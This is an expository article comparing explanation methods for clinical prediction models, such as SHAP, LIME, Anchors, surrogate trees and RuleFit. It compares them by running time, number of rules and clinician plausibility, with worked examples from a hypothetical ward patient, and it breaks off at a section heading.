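# Comparing explanation methods on clinical data by running time, number of rules and expert-verified plausibility

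## Clinical prediction models and the explanations being compared

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death in intensive care, an infection, or readmission within 30 days. Some of these models fit on a page, and a doctor can read them. Others combine hundreds of decision trees, so a doctor needs a separate explanation to see why the model rates a patient as high risk. Researchers have proposed many methods for producing these explanations. It is hard to settle which method serves doctors best, because an explanation can be quick to compute but tedious to read, or short but wrong about the model.

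### The data and the task

Most of these models use tabular data. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022) lists demographics, questionnaire answers, laboratory tests and vital signs among the data in electronic health records. Hospitals also add codes for diagnoses and procedures. Each row represents one patient, one hospital stay or one window of time, and each column represents one measurement. There can be thousands of columns, most of them irrelevant to any given question. Only a few may matter much for predicting death in intensive care, such as serum lactate (an acid that builds up when tissues run short of oxygen), blood pressure and a score for organ failure (*Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction*, 2026).

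*Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) describes a system from the University Hospital Zurich with a typical prediction task. For patients who have had a bleed around the brain, it predicts whether the brain will run short of blood within the next 48 hours. It uses 60 factors, including age, medical history, severity scores from admission, 30 laboratory results and 15 blood gas values. The developers trained and tested it on 143 patients, 48% of whom had the event. That split is unusually even. Septic shock and hospital-acquired infections are much rarer, and rarity makes some measures of success misleading.

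Developers have long favored ensembles of decision trees for data like these. An ensemble adds up or averages the outputs of many trees. The 2026 benchmark found tree ensembles consistently competitive on two large intensive care databases, where several neural networks ranked below plain logistic regression. A newer kind of model, pretrained on other tables, had the best average rank after the researchers gave it a way to look up relevant past patients. Clinicians cannot read either tree ensembles or this newer kind of model directly.

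### Two routes to an explanation

One option is to use only an intrinsic model, which people can read directly and which therefore serves as its own explanation. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions with a prediction at the end of each path. A rule list is a sequence of IF-THEN statements in which the first one that fits the patient determines the prediction. A risk score assigns points to each finding and adds them up. An additive model also adds up contributions, but it uses a curve for each variable instead of fixed points. Hospital staff know the simplest of these well. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia, found that crude rule-based scores were still prevalent and that three of the 14 worked with paper charts.

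When the model itself serves as the explanation, the explanation cannot misdescribe it. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, recommend this approach wherever the model is simple enough for clinicians to interpret. They cite an additive model for pneumonia in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death, an error that researchers could see in the model and correct. But "intrinsic" explanations are not always simple. Markus and colleagues point out that a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

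The other route keeps the complex model and adds a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training without changing the model. Developers choose this route when they expect a readable model to predict less well, but they cannot be certain of the explanation's fidelity, meaning how closely it agrees with the model.

Explanations can also be local, accounting for one patient's prediction, or global, accounting for the model as a whole. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) note that users of local explanations have to check every prediction separately, while users of a global explanation can inspect it once, provided that it approximates the model well. A doctor deciding about one patient will mostly want a local explanation, and a committee deciding whether to install the system will want a global one. The two may differ,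 since a variable that matters little across the hospital can determine the prediction for one patient.

### One patient, five methods

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman on a general ward has a lactate of 4.1 mmol/L, which is high, and a systolic blood pressure of 92 mmHg, which is low. She takes 24 breaths a minute, and her creatinine, a marker of kidney function, is normal. A black-box model predicts a 0.62 probability that she will deteriorate within 48 hours, compared with its average prediction of 0.12 over all patients.

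**SHAP** gives every variable a number, and these numbers add up to the gap between the average prediction and hers. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from game theory, where a Shapley value is a player's fair share of a joint payout. For variable *i* out of *M* variables it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

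where *F* is the set of all variables and *v(S)* is the prediction one would expect from knowing only the variables in *S*. Suppose for a moment that the model had just two inputs, and that the expected prediction was 0.12 with neither, 0.36 with lactate alone, 0.26 with blood pressure alone and 0.62 with both. Lactate adds 0.24 if it comes first and 0.36 if it comes second, so its value is 0.30. Blood pressure adds 0.14 or 0.26 and gets 0.20. Together they make up the 0.50 between 0.12 and 0.62.

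Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum, only this formula meets three conditions: the values add up to the prediction, a missing variable gets zero, and the value assigned to a variable never falls when its contribution to the model rises. The proof takes *v* as fixed, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of *v* also matters. One can define *v* by averaging over patients who resemble this woman in the known variables, or over all patients as if the variables were independent. Lactate and blood pressure tend to become abnormal together in shock, so the two choices can give her different values from the same model.

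**LIME** also gives weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many altered copies of a patient's data, run the model on each, and fit a linear formula to the results in which the copies most like the original count most. They cap the number of variables, so the output is a short list of variables with positive or negative weights, which need not add up to the prediction. In their illustration of a flu diagnosis, sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

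Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) also developed **Anchors**, which explains a prediction by searching for a rule made up of a few conditions. When those conditions hold, the model gives the same answer at least 95% of the time, even if the other variables change. If several rules meet this threshold, the method chooses the one that applies most widely.

**A surrogate tree** is a decision tree trained to copy the black box. Bastani and colleagues built one for a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 variables. They generated artificial patients, labeled them with the forest's predictions, and trained a 31-node tree on them. The same tree applies to every patient, and each patient's path through it amounts to a rule.

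RuleFit is an intrinsically interpretable model, although people often list it with post-hoc methods. As described in Friedman and Popescu's *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), it grows many small trees on the patients' actual outcomes and turns every node below the root into a rule, so a tree with five leaves yields eight rules. A regression then gives each rule a weight and sets many of the weights to zero. The version in *Causal rule ensemble approach for multi-arm data* (2025) also has linear terms, because linear relationships are hard to represent with rules.

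For the invented patient the five outputs might look like this:

| Method | Output | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Average 0.12; lactate +0.24; blood pressure +0.17; breathing rate +0.08; age +0.05; creatinine −0.04; total 0.62 | The black box, for her |
| LIME | Lactate above 2.5: +0.21; systolic pressure below 100: +0.15; normal creatinine: −0.03 | The black box, for patients much like her |
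| Anchors | IF lactate is above 2.5 AND systolic pressure is below 100 THEN the model predicts deterioration | The black box, for everyone who meets the conditions |
| Surrogate tree | Lactate above 2.5? Yes. Systolic pressure below 100? Yes. Deterioration. (Plus all the other branches) | The black box as a whole, approximately |
| RuleFit | Start at 0.03; IF lactate is above 2.5 AND systolic pressure is below 100, add 0.40; IF age is above 65 AND breathing rate is above 22, add 0.05; add 0.005 per breath a minute; total 0.60 | Its own prediction, hence 0.60 and not 0.62 |

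A doctor learns from the weights that lactate counted for more than blood pressure and that the normal creatinine counted slightly against the alarm. The anchor doesn't rank the features, but it states clearly when it applies, so the doctor can check whether another patient meets the same two conditions. With weights, it is unclear which other patients the explanation applies to. Ribeiro and colleagues show this with film reviews, where "not" gets a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad". A reader who applies that weight to the next sentence will misread it.

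How many cases a few anchors can cover depends on the model. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) tested anchors on a 400-tree model that predicted hospital readmission, and two anchors accounted for the model's behavior on 81% of the cases. This was a favorable example because the model behaved simply over most of its range.

Readers can also mistake a weight for the effect of a treatment. Bienefeld and colleagues warn that entering a lower creatinine value into the Zurich system may lower the risk score, but the patient's actual risk may not change because the model learned only correlations.

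### Coverage, precision, accuracy and AUROC

Suppose the hospital applies the rule from the table (lactate above 2.5 and systolic pressure below 100) to 1,000 patients, of whom 120 deteriorate. Of the 80 patients who meet the rule's conditions, 60 deteriorate. The rule's coverage, the share of all patients who meet its conditions, is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. Its precision, the share of covered patients who have the outcome it predicts, is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Some authors call coverage "support".

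Accuracy is the share of all predictions that match what happened. If the hospital predicts deterioration for the 80 covered patients and no deterioration for the other 920, it is right about 60 of the first group and 860 of the second, which makes 92%. That is only four percentage points better than predicting "no deterioration" for all 1,000 patients, which gives 88% but identifies none of the patients who deteriorate. In the diabetes data of Bastani and colleagues, where 11.8% of patients had the disease, predicting that nobody had it would also give about 88%.

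AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is less vulnerable to this problem. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, with ties counting half. The empty prediction ties every pair and scores 0.5, the same as chance. The rule, used as a two-level score, ranks the patient with the outcome higher in 51,600 of the 105,600 pairs and ties in 52,800, which gives 0.74. AUROC depends only on the order of the patients, so a model that halved every probability would keep the same score while badly understating the risk.

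Ribeiro and colleagues measure an anchor's precision against the model's predictions, not patient outcomes. If the black box predicts deterioration for 76 of the 80 patients covered by an anchor for deterioration, the anchor has a precision of 95%, even if a quarter of the 80 stay well. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) loosely describes the precision of anchors as the fraction of correct predictions, which a doctor could easily take to mean correct about patients.

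### The criteria, and the clinician as reader

Explanation methods are worth comparing on running time, the number and length of their rules, the accuracy and fidelity lost for simplicity, and whether experts can confirm the explanations. Expert confirmation covers both plausibility, which is agreement with what experts believe, and the more demanding test of whether an expert can use the explanation to detect that a particular prediction is wrong.

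Developers and clinicians weigh these differently. At the Zurich hospital, Bienefeld and colleagues followed both groups for about a year as they designed the system together. The developers wanted clinicians to understand the model, so they put SHAP-style values on the screen. The clinicians found the values for changing laboratory results unhelpful ("I am not a mathematician", one said) and wanted to know whether the result made clinical sense. Only four developers took part, all at one hospital, so the study, though careful, is weak evidence about developers in general.

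Time explains part of the difference. A senior physician in the Zurich study wanted to judge within minutes whether a high score made sense and whether to order an emergency scan. In the interviews about computer-read heart tracings in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, one clinician wanted to know less, and most did not particularly want to see how an algorithm reached its answer so long as it was highly accurate. Rahman and colleagues similarly found that when two explanation methods named different main factors for the same patient, the doctors and nurses did not much mind, provided the alert was right. But their scenarios contained only correct alerts, whereas clinicians on a ward do not yet know whether an alert is correct.

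Clinicians are also responsible for the patient and, as Markus and colleagues note, have to justify their decisions to colleagues and to the patient. In a study of HIV care, *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, prescribing staff were more likely than their colleagues to link their hesitancy about AI to decision-making authority and liability. In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US drug and device regulator, explains how the agency interprets the conditions for this exclusion. A summary by the law firm Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), lists four conditions, one of which is that the clinician can independently review the basis for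 a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it.

Clinicians also know things that are not in the table. A Zurich physician said that the system "cannot see, hear, or touch the patient", and gave the example of someone who can no longer move an arm. None of the five methods can give weight to that symptom if the data has no column for it. Another doctor on the unit asked for a field for entering physical examination findings, to see how they would combine with the rest.

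## Running time: what is measured and when it matters

Published times for explaining a single prediction range from hundredths of a second to more than two hours. Some of that gap comes from the methods, and much of the rest depends on which models researchers explained, which computers they used and which steps they timed. A time from one paper is therefore a poor guide to how long a method would take in a hospital.

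### Training, extraction and the cost per patient

Papers use "running time" for three different measurements. Training time is how long it takes to build the model, and developers repeat this step whenever they retrain. Extraction time is how long it takes to produce a global explanation, such as a surrogate tree, which is done once. Time per patient is the wait between asking why a patient scored 0.62 and getting an answer, and it is the only one of the three that a doctor on the ward notices.

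Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, work out the running time of extracting rules from a tree ensemble. A full tree of height *h* has 2^*h* leaves, and the path to each leaf is a rule, so *K* trees give at most *K* × 2^*h* rules. Their method checks every condition of every rule against all *n* patients, which takes time proportional to *K* × 2^*h* × *n* × *h*. For 100 trees of height 6 and 10,000 patients, that is 6,400 rules and 384 million checks. A computer does this quickly and only has to repeat it when the model changes, although picking a short, readable subset of the rules takes further time. Extracting rules from a neural network is also done only once per model.

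A method can look fast because its designers moved computation from explanation to training. *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2022) describes SELOR, which rebuilds neural networks so that every prediction passes through a logical rule that serves as the explanation. In a test predicting income from census data, SELOR took 0.015 seconds to explain one person's prediction, while LIME took 2.5 seconds. But SELOR also needed an extra component that took about 25 minutes to train, and each pass over the training data took 98 seconds, compared with 13 for the ordinary network. Counting only the extra component's training time, SELOR takes less total time than LIME after about 600 explanations. A hospital that scores its patients every hour would reach that number within a day, but a researcher who wants to look at 20 cases would not. The paper lists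 training and explanation times in separate columns, so readers can do this calculation.

### Where the time goes

The exact Shapley formula needs the expected prediction *v(S)* for every subset *S* of the variables, and *M* variables have 2^*M* subsets. The invented patient's five variables have 32 subsets, few enough to evaluate easily. Twenty variables have just over a million. The 60 factors in the Zurich system have about 1.15 × 10^18, and a computer that handled a million subsets a second would need about 36,500 years for one patient.

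Each subset also requires more than one prediction. Most models cannot run with a variable missing, so the software fills the gap with values from a background sample of other patients and averages the resulting predictions. With 100 background patients, every subset requires 100 predictions.

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method from Lundberg and Lee, runs the model on a sample of feature subsets instead of all of them. It then fits a weighted regression whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values. The running time is the number of sampled subsets times the size of the background sample times the time for one prediction. The user chooses the number of subsets, and using fewer makes the values noisier.

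Tree ensembles allow a much quicker calculation, usually called TreeSHAP. A leaf depends only on the variables that the tree tests on the way to it, so in a tree of depth 6 no leaf depends on more than six variables, however many columns the table has. TreeSHAP goes through the leaves and keeps track of how many subsets of each size lead there. Shapley values for a sum of trees are the sums of the values for each tree, so it can treat the trees one by one. For *T* trees with at most *L* leaves and depth *D*, the time grows as

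$$O(T L D^2) \quad\text{instead of}\quad O(T L\, 2^M).$$

For 500 trees, each with 64 leaves and depth 6, the method takes about 1.2 million elementary steps, which run in milliseconds and require no calls to the model. A variant that averages over a background sample takes longer as the sample grows. Neither variant works for a neural network.

LIME's running time is easier to estimate, because the number of altered copies is fixed and each needs one prediction from the model being explained. Fitting a linear model to 5,000 copies with 60 variables takes only around 18 million multiplications, so for most explained models nearly all the time is spent on predictions.

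Anchors has no fixed budget. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, describe the search. It starts from an empty rule and forms every rule with one condition that fits the patient. For each candidate it generates altered patients who meet the condition and counts how often the model repeats its original prediction. An algorithm for allocating samples gives more of them to candidates that are hard to tell apart. If a candidate reaches the required precision, the search ends and returns the one with the widest coverage. Otherwise it keeps the most precise candidate, adds a second condition in every possible way, and samples again. For a final rule with *k* conditions and a model that takes time *T* per prediction, Yu and colleagues give the average cost as

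$$O\big(k \cdot M \log M \cdot \log(M/\tau) \cdot T\big),$$

where τ is the precision threshold, normally 0.95. Going from 60 variables to 600 multiplies this by about 24. The cost also depends on the patient, because someone whom the model places near a decision boundary tends to need a longer rule and more samples to confirm it.

Suppose the Zurich hospital wanted to explain one patient with all 60 factors. KernelSHAP's usual default is 2*M* + 2,048 subsets, which is 2,168 here. LIME's usual default for tables is 5,000 copies. For Anchors, assume the search ends with two conditions and uses 200 samples per candidate on average. It then needs (60 + 59) × 200 = 23,800 predictions.

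| Method | Predictions for one patient | Model making 100,000 predictions a second | Model making 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 5,000 | 0.05 s | 5 s |
| KernelSHAP, 10 background patients | 21,680 | 0.2 s | 22 s |
| Anchors, two conditions | 23,800 | 0.2 s | 24 s |
| KernelSHAP, 100 background patients | 216,800 | 2.2 s | 217 s |

Anchors is nine times faster than KernelSHAP or slightly slower, depending only on the background size, which many papers don't report. The speed of the model matters even more, since it changes the running time in every row by a factor of 100. In practice, Anchors would probably be somewhat slower than in the table, because it sends its samples to the model in small batches, and prediction is most efficient in large ones.

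### Two comparisons on health data

ElShawi, Sherif and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability in healthcare*, compared six local methods on several types of real healthcare data. The methods were LIME; ILIME, a variant of LIME; SHAP; Anchors; LORE, which finds a rule with a genetic algorithm; and MAPLE, which uses a tree ensemble to determine which past patients count in a local linear formula. They scored the methods on execution time and six other measures.

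SHAP had the shortest average time across the data sets. Anchors scored highest for trust on every data set, and SHAP and MAPLE were the best at helping participants detect bias. MAPLE scored highest and LIME lowest on identity, which is whether the same patient gets the same explanation twice. LIME's low score would be expected because it draws new random samples on each run. This randomness may also have helped LIME score highest on separability, which is whether different patients get different explanations.

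So the fastest method was not the one that scored best for trust. A hospital also cannot tell from a time ranking averaged over data sets which method would be fastest for its own model. In the worked example, changing only the size of the background sample can change whether SHAP or Anchors is faster.

*Ada-WHIPS* (Hatwell, Gaber and Azad, 2020) explains AdaBoost, a black-box model that builds many small trees, each concentrating on the patients the earlier ones got wrong. The method collects the conditions on the patient's path through each tree, weights them, and adds them to a single rule as long as the rule improves. Because it takes conditions straight from the trees, it does not need to generate artificial patients and run the model on them. The paper compares it with Anchors and LORE on nine data sets, including foetal heart tracings, thyroid tests, hospital readmissions and a large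 British household survey. The models had between 200 and 1,600 trees, and everything ran on one desktop computer.

Ada-WHIPS and Anchors took about the same time, from a fraction of a second to two or three minutes per patient. LORE took 25 to 30 minutes per patient on the readmission data and over two hours on the household survey, and it crashed on one of the mental health surveys. Hatwell and colleagues found from LORE's code that its genetic algorithm could not run in parallel, so a bigger computer would not have helped much. They reported LORE's results only for the five data sets on which it finished.

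They suggest that three minutes still counts as real time in a medical consultation. That seems too long, at least for an emergency: the senior physician in Zurich wanted to judge within minutes whether to order a scan, and the explanation alone would use up that time. Anchors needs continuous measurements divided into bands, so they trained a second set of models on banded data for it to explain. On the thyroid data, the two AdaBoost models of the same type had accuracies of 97% and 80%. The two methods were therefore explaining different models, so their similar running times are only roughly comparable.

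### Why rankings do not transfer

Mainali, Psychoula and Petitcolas (2022), in *ExMo*, timed several methods on detecting fraud in online payment records. On a server processor, LIME took 3.25 seconds, SHAP 5.21 and Anchors 67.25, about 20 times as long as LIME. Two rule lists, which are intrinsic models, took about 0.4 seconds to predict and explain together, because explaining a case only requires finding the first rule that fits. That time excludes training, in which the learning algorithm behind both lists searched through thousands of candidate rules over many thousands of steps.

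Lee and colleagues found the opposite order on the census data, with Anchors taking 1.18 seconds and LIME 2.5 seconds. On restaurant and shop reviews, which they classified with a large language model, Anchors took 2,854 seconds (more than 47 minutes) and LIME took 55 seconds. Anchors was about twice as fast as LIME on one data set and about 50 times slower on the other, even though the same team ran both comparisons.

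The number of possible conditions probably explains a good part of this. The census table has 14 variables, the payment table has 54, and in a review every word is a possible condition. The speed of the model accounts for much of the rest. When Yu and colleagues ran Anchors on the census data with three models, the times differed by a factor of almost 50.

| Study | Model and data | LIME | Anchors |
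|---|---|---|---|
| Mainali and colleagues | Small neural network, payments | 3.25 s | 67.25 s |
| Lee and colleagues | Neural network, census | 2.5 s | 1.18 s |
| Lee and colleagues | Language model, reviews | 55 s | 2,854 s |
| Yu and colleagues | Boosted trees, census | | 0.18 s |
| Yu and colleagues | Neural network, census | | 0.23 s |
| Yu and colleagues | Random forest, census | | 8.51 s |

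Lee's team and Yu's team both ran Anchors on a three-layer neural network for the census task, but Lee's team reported 1.18 seconds and Yu's team 0.23, a fivefold difference. The method and data were the same, so hardware, software and settings must account for the difference.

SHAP's running time also depends on the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) reports that SHAP took 1.6 seconds to estimate 1,000 variable contributions for a small neural network and 94.9 seconds for a random forest. A fast result on a neural network therefore doesn't mean that the general version of SHAP will be fast on a hospital's random forest, for which TreeSHAP is the better choice.

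Which of two techniques computes the same score faster can depend on the data set. *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a global measure of how much each variable adds beyond the variables most closely related to it, and estimates it with two statistical techniques. On simulated household electricity data with 20 variables, a technique based on ranks and correlations took 0.45 seconds and one based on nearest neighbors took 4.4. On smartphone motion data with 561 variables, the rank-based technique took 451 seconds and the nearest-neighbor one took 140. A test on the household data alone would therefore have favored the technique that was slower on the motion data. The two data sets also differ in other ways, so the number of variables may not fully explain the reversal.

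### How fast explanations are now

Most of the timings above date from 2020 to 2022. The exact times are now of historical interest, but the reasons behind them still hold. The current difficulty is with tabular foundation models, the pretrained models that did well on the intensive care databases. They need little or no training on site, but they take the hospital's past patients as part of the input for every prediction. This moves computation from training to prediction, which is a problem for explanation methods that need thousands of predictions.

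*PACE* (2026) timed the computation of SHAP values for TabICL on a consumer graphics card, with 1,000 rows of data. It took 2,497 seconds (about 42 minutes) for a table of 2,000 variables, and the time grew roughly with the square of the number of variables. Hospital records can easily have 2,000 columns once diagnosis and procedure codes are included. The SHAP values were used to rank variables over a whole data set, so the computation only has to run once. *PACE* proposes an alternative that takes about two seconds, but it selects variables and does not explain individual patients.

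KernelSHAP can be slow on small tables too. In *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, Sena and Azevedo (2026) ran it on a foundation model in batches of 50 cases, with a background sample of 150. A batch took 126 seconds (2.5 per person) on a diabetes data set with eight variables and 1,132 seconds (about 23 per person) on a liver disease data set with ten. Their own model, ShapPFN, produces the prediction and an estimate of the Shapley values in one pass, and took 0.04 seconds per batch on each data set.

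ShapPFN is this fast because most of the computation is done in advance, during training. Sena and Azevedo trained it on 256,000 artificial data sets, with a penalty whenever its contributions failed to behave like Shapley values. Its values agreed closely with KernelSHAP's on the 14 data sets they could check, all of which had few variables because KernelSHAP was too slow on data sets with more. But ShapPFN can explain only its own predictions, so a hospital that already has a model would have to replace it.

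*ExplainerPFN* estimates feature contributions from the data and the predictions without running the model again. It took between two and three seconds whether the predictions came from a neural network or a random forest. This is useful when the model is slow or inaccessible, as with a vendor's product, but the estimate is based on less information than SHAP uses.

Foundation models can also speed up the computation of conditional Shapley values, which account for links between features such as lactate and blood pressure. This computation requires estimating, for every subset of features, what the model would predict for patients with those particular values. Doing this by regression used to mean training a new model for each subset. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) used TabPFN, a foundation model that needs no retraining.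 TabPFN was the most accurate method in most of the paper's tests, and in the others it came close to the best method in a fraction of the time.

Anchors has also become faster. Yu and colleagues store a short, general version of each rule the search finds, and when a similar case comes along, the search starts from that version instead of an empty rule. This made Anchors 1.8 to 2.1 times faster on the census data and 8.7 times faster on a language model that classified film reviews, where the average time fell from 513 seconds to 59. The rules for the language model got a little worse, growing from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions on average while their coverage fell from 10% to 9%. For a clinician, an extra condition in every rule may well be worse than a few seconds' wait.

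### When time decides

A doctor who opens a patient's record expects the explanation to appear with the score, which in practice means in under a second. TreeSHAP and intrinsic models easily meet that limit. In the worked example, LIME also meets it if the model is fast. KernelSHAP on a foundation model is too slow, going by the 2.5 seconds that Sena and Azevedo measured on a table of only eight variables.

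A hospital can sometimes compute explanations before the doctor needs them. If the system scores 1,000 inpatients every hour, one computer has 3.6 seconds for each. At the 8.5 seconds that Anchors took with a random forest, a full round would last about two hours and 20 minutes, and the explanations would fall further behind each hour. Three computers could keep up, since each patient's explanation can be computed separately. One computer would also be enough if the system computed explanations only for patients who trigger an alert and 5% of them did, which would leave 72 seconds for each.

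Computing in advance does not help when a doctor changes an input value or when a patient has just arrived in the emergency department. The developers in Zurich showed how the risk score would change if a laboratory value changed, and a tool that lets clinicians try out values has to compute a new answer each time. In both cases, a method can be too slow per patient to use, whatever its other merits.

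An audit, by contrast, can run overnight or over a weekend. A committee that wants to know whether the model treats older patients differently might explain 10,000 past stays. In an eight-hour night, one computer has 2.9 seconds per stay, and over a weekend it has much more. Nearly every method discussed here is fast enough with a fast model, and the committee can use a larger background sample or more subsets to get steadier values. LORE is still too slow, because at 25 minutes per patient the audit would take almost six months.

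Once a method is fast enough for its intended use, more speed adds very little benefit. A clinician will take longer to read any of these explanations than a computer takes to produce one with TreeSHAP, and the difference between 0.04 and 0.4 seconds should not influence the choice of method.

### What a timing report should contain

A report of running times should first describe the hardware in enough detail for readers to judge it. Hatwell and colleagues name the processor, memory and operating system. Yu and colleagues give the number of graphics cards, their memory and a minimum core count, but they don't name the cards or the processor.

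The number of model calls matters more than the running time in seconds, because it does not depend on the computer. A hospital can multiply it by the prediction time of its own model to get a usable estimate of the running time before installing anything. Yu and colleagues report saving 54% of samples with the random forest and 87% with the language model. A comparison should also report the settings that determine the number of calls, which are the number of subsets and the size of the background sample for SHAP, and the precision threshold and the required certainty for Anchors. Yu and colleagues set the error probability at 0.6, which by their own definition means accepting a rule if the chance that it meets the precision threshold is at least 40%, so requiring 95% would take longer.

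Average running times can mislead. Sena and Azevedo report that KernelSHAP took 610 seconds on average over 14 data sets, but two of the data sets account for three-quarters of the total, and the median is about 114 seconds. A ward needs the median to know how long an explanation usually takes, and the slowest cases to know how often a doctor will give up waiting. This especially applies to Anchors, because its running time varies from patient to patient. Hatwell and colleagues show the whole distribution for each data set.

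The report should also time each stage separately. Sengupta and colleagues separate variable selection, estimation, the repeated runs that measure uncertainty and the final ranking, and compare methods only within the same session on the same data. If a method stores earlier results, its running time also depends on the order of the patients. The memory that Yu and colleagues use takes up to about 100 cases to fill, so the first patients after installation will wait longer than average.

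Researchers should set a time limit in advance and report what happened to the runs that reached it. Dropping those runs makes a slow method look better than it is, since only its quick runs remain. LORE's results for five data sets, for example, would look respectable if the other four were left out. The median of all runs is unaffected by the limit as long as fewer than half of them reach it, because it depends only on those runs being longer than the limit, not on their exact length.

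A fair report for an invented hospital might read: "We explained 500 patients one at a time on an eight-core processor without a graphics card. KernelSHAP used 2,168 subsets and 100 background patients, or 216,800 predictions per patient. The median running time was 2.3 seconds, the slowest 5% of runs took more than 4.1 seconds, and three runs reached the 60-second limit and gave no explanation. These times exclude the 11 minutes spent training the model."

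## Number of rules as a measure of simplicity

Researchers usually estimate the effort of reading an explanation by counting its rules. Counting is simple and requires no volunteers, but the result is easy to misread because the same model can have two rules or four depending on how it is written.

### What there is to count

Take a rule set with *R* rules, in which rule *i* has *a_i* conditions. *R* itself is the number of rules. The other two measures that need only the text of the rules are

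$$\text{total conditions} = \sum_{i=1}^{R} a_i \qquad \text{average rule length} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} a_i$$

Even these leave some room for choice, since "lactate between 2.5 and 4" is either one range or two thresholds.

Two more measures need patients as well as rules. Let *C_i* be the patients who meet the conditions of rule *i*, out of *N* patients in all. The share of patients covered by no rule is

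$$1 - \frac{|C_1 \cup C_2 \cup \dots \cup C_R|}{N}$$

and the overlap is the share of patients that two rules have in common, averaged over all pairs of rules:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{|C_i \cap C_j|}{N}$$

When overlapping rules predict different outcomes for the same patient, the reader has to know which rule takes priority.

None of these measures gives the work involved in reading the explanation for one patient. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) proposes a measure that does, called CREP (Complexity of Rules with Empirical Probability):

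$$\text{CREP} = \sum_{i} p_i \, n_i$$

Here *p_i* is the share of patients whose prediction comes from rule *i*, and *n_i* is the number of conditions a reader checks to reach that prediction. In a decision tree, *n_i* is the number of conditions on one path. In an ordered list, it counts the conditions in the rule and in every rule above it, because the reader has to rule those out first. For a patient who fits no rule in an unordered set, it counts every condition in the set.

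### One tree written three ways

Suppose the hospital with 1,000 patients uses a small decision tree. The top question is whether lactate is above 2.5. If so, the next question is whether systolic pressure is below 100, and if not, whether the patient takes more than 28 breaths a minute. The tree has four paths:

- Lactate above 2.5, pressure below 100: deterioration (80 patients)
- Lactate above 2.5, pressure 100 or higher: no deterioration (120 patients)
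- Lactate 2.5 or lower, more than 28 breaths: deterioration (40 patients)
- Lactate 2.5 or lower, 28 breaths or fewer: no deterioration (760 patients)

The same model can be written as an ordered list: IF lactate is above 2.5 AND pressure is below 100 THEN deterioration; ELSE IF lactate is above 2.5 THEN no deterioration; ELSE IF there are more than 28 breaths THEN deterioration; ELSE no deterioration.

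As an unordered set, it needs only the two paths that end in deterioration, plus a default of "no deterioration" for everyone else.

The counts in the table exclude the default. For the overlap in the ordered list, we assume that 50 of the patients with high lactate also take more than 28 breaths, and that 30 of those 50 have low pressure.

| Measure | Tree | Ordered list | Unordered set |
|---|---|---|---|
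| Number of rules | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Total conditions | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Average rule length | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Overlap | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Patients covered by no rule | 0% | 76% | 88% |
| Rules read per patient | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Conditions read per patient (CREP) | 2.0 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

All three versions make the same prediction for every patient. The unordered set has half as many rules as the tree but requires nearly twice as many conditions for the average patient. A paper that compared a tree from one method with an unordered set from another could therefore report a difference in simplicity that comes entirely from the format.

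CREP has two weaknesses. It does not account for how an attentive reader skips the rest of a rule once one condition fails and remembers the lactate value from one line to the next. Such a reader looks up two measurements per patient in all three versions. CREP also averages over all patients. Most patients on a ward are stable, but a doctor is more likely to read the explanation for one who has set off an alarm. For the 120 patients flagged here, the tree and the unordered set both take 2.0 conditions, and the list takes 2.7. The 2024 paper offers a version of CREP that treats the outcomes separately, which partly addresses the averaging problem.

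In the paper's tests on ten public data sets, including heart disease and mammography, the ranking of methods depended on the measure. RuleCOSI+, which condenses a tree ensemble into an ordered list of rules, had the fewest rules on most of the data sets but a high CREP. Re-RX with J48graft, which extracts rules from a neural network, had one of the lowest CREP values over all ten data sets, although it averaged 4.8 rules on the mammography data against 2.2 for RuleCOSI+. The team that proposed CREP also wrote the Re-RX software it tested, so a comparison by another group would be more convincing.

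With RuleFit, a reader has to go through the whole set of rules to check the total for each patient.

### A small count can mean an empty explanation

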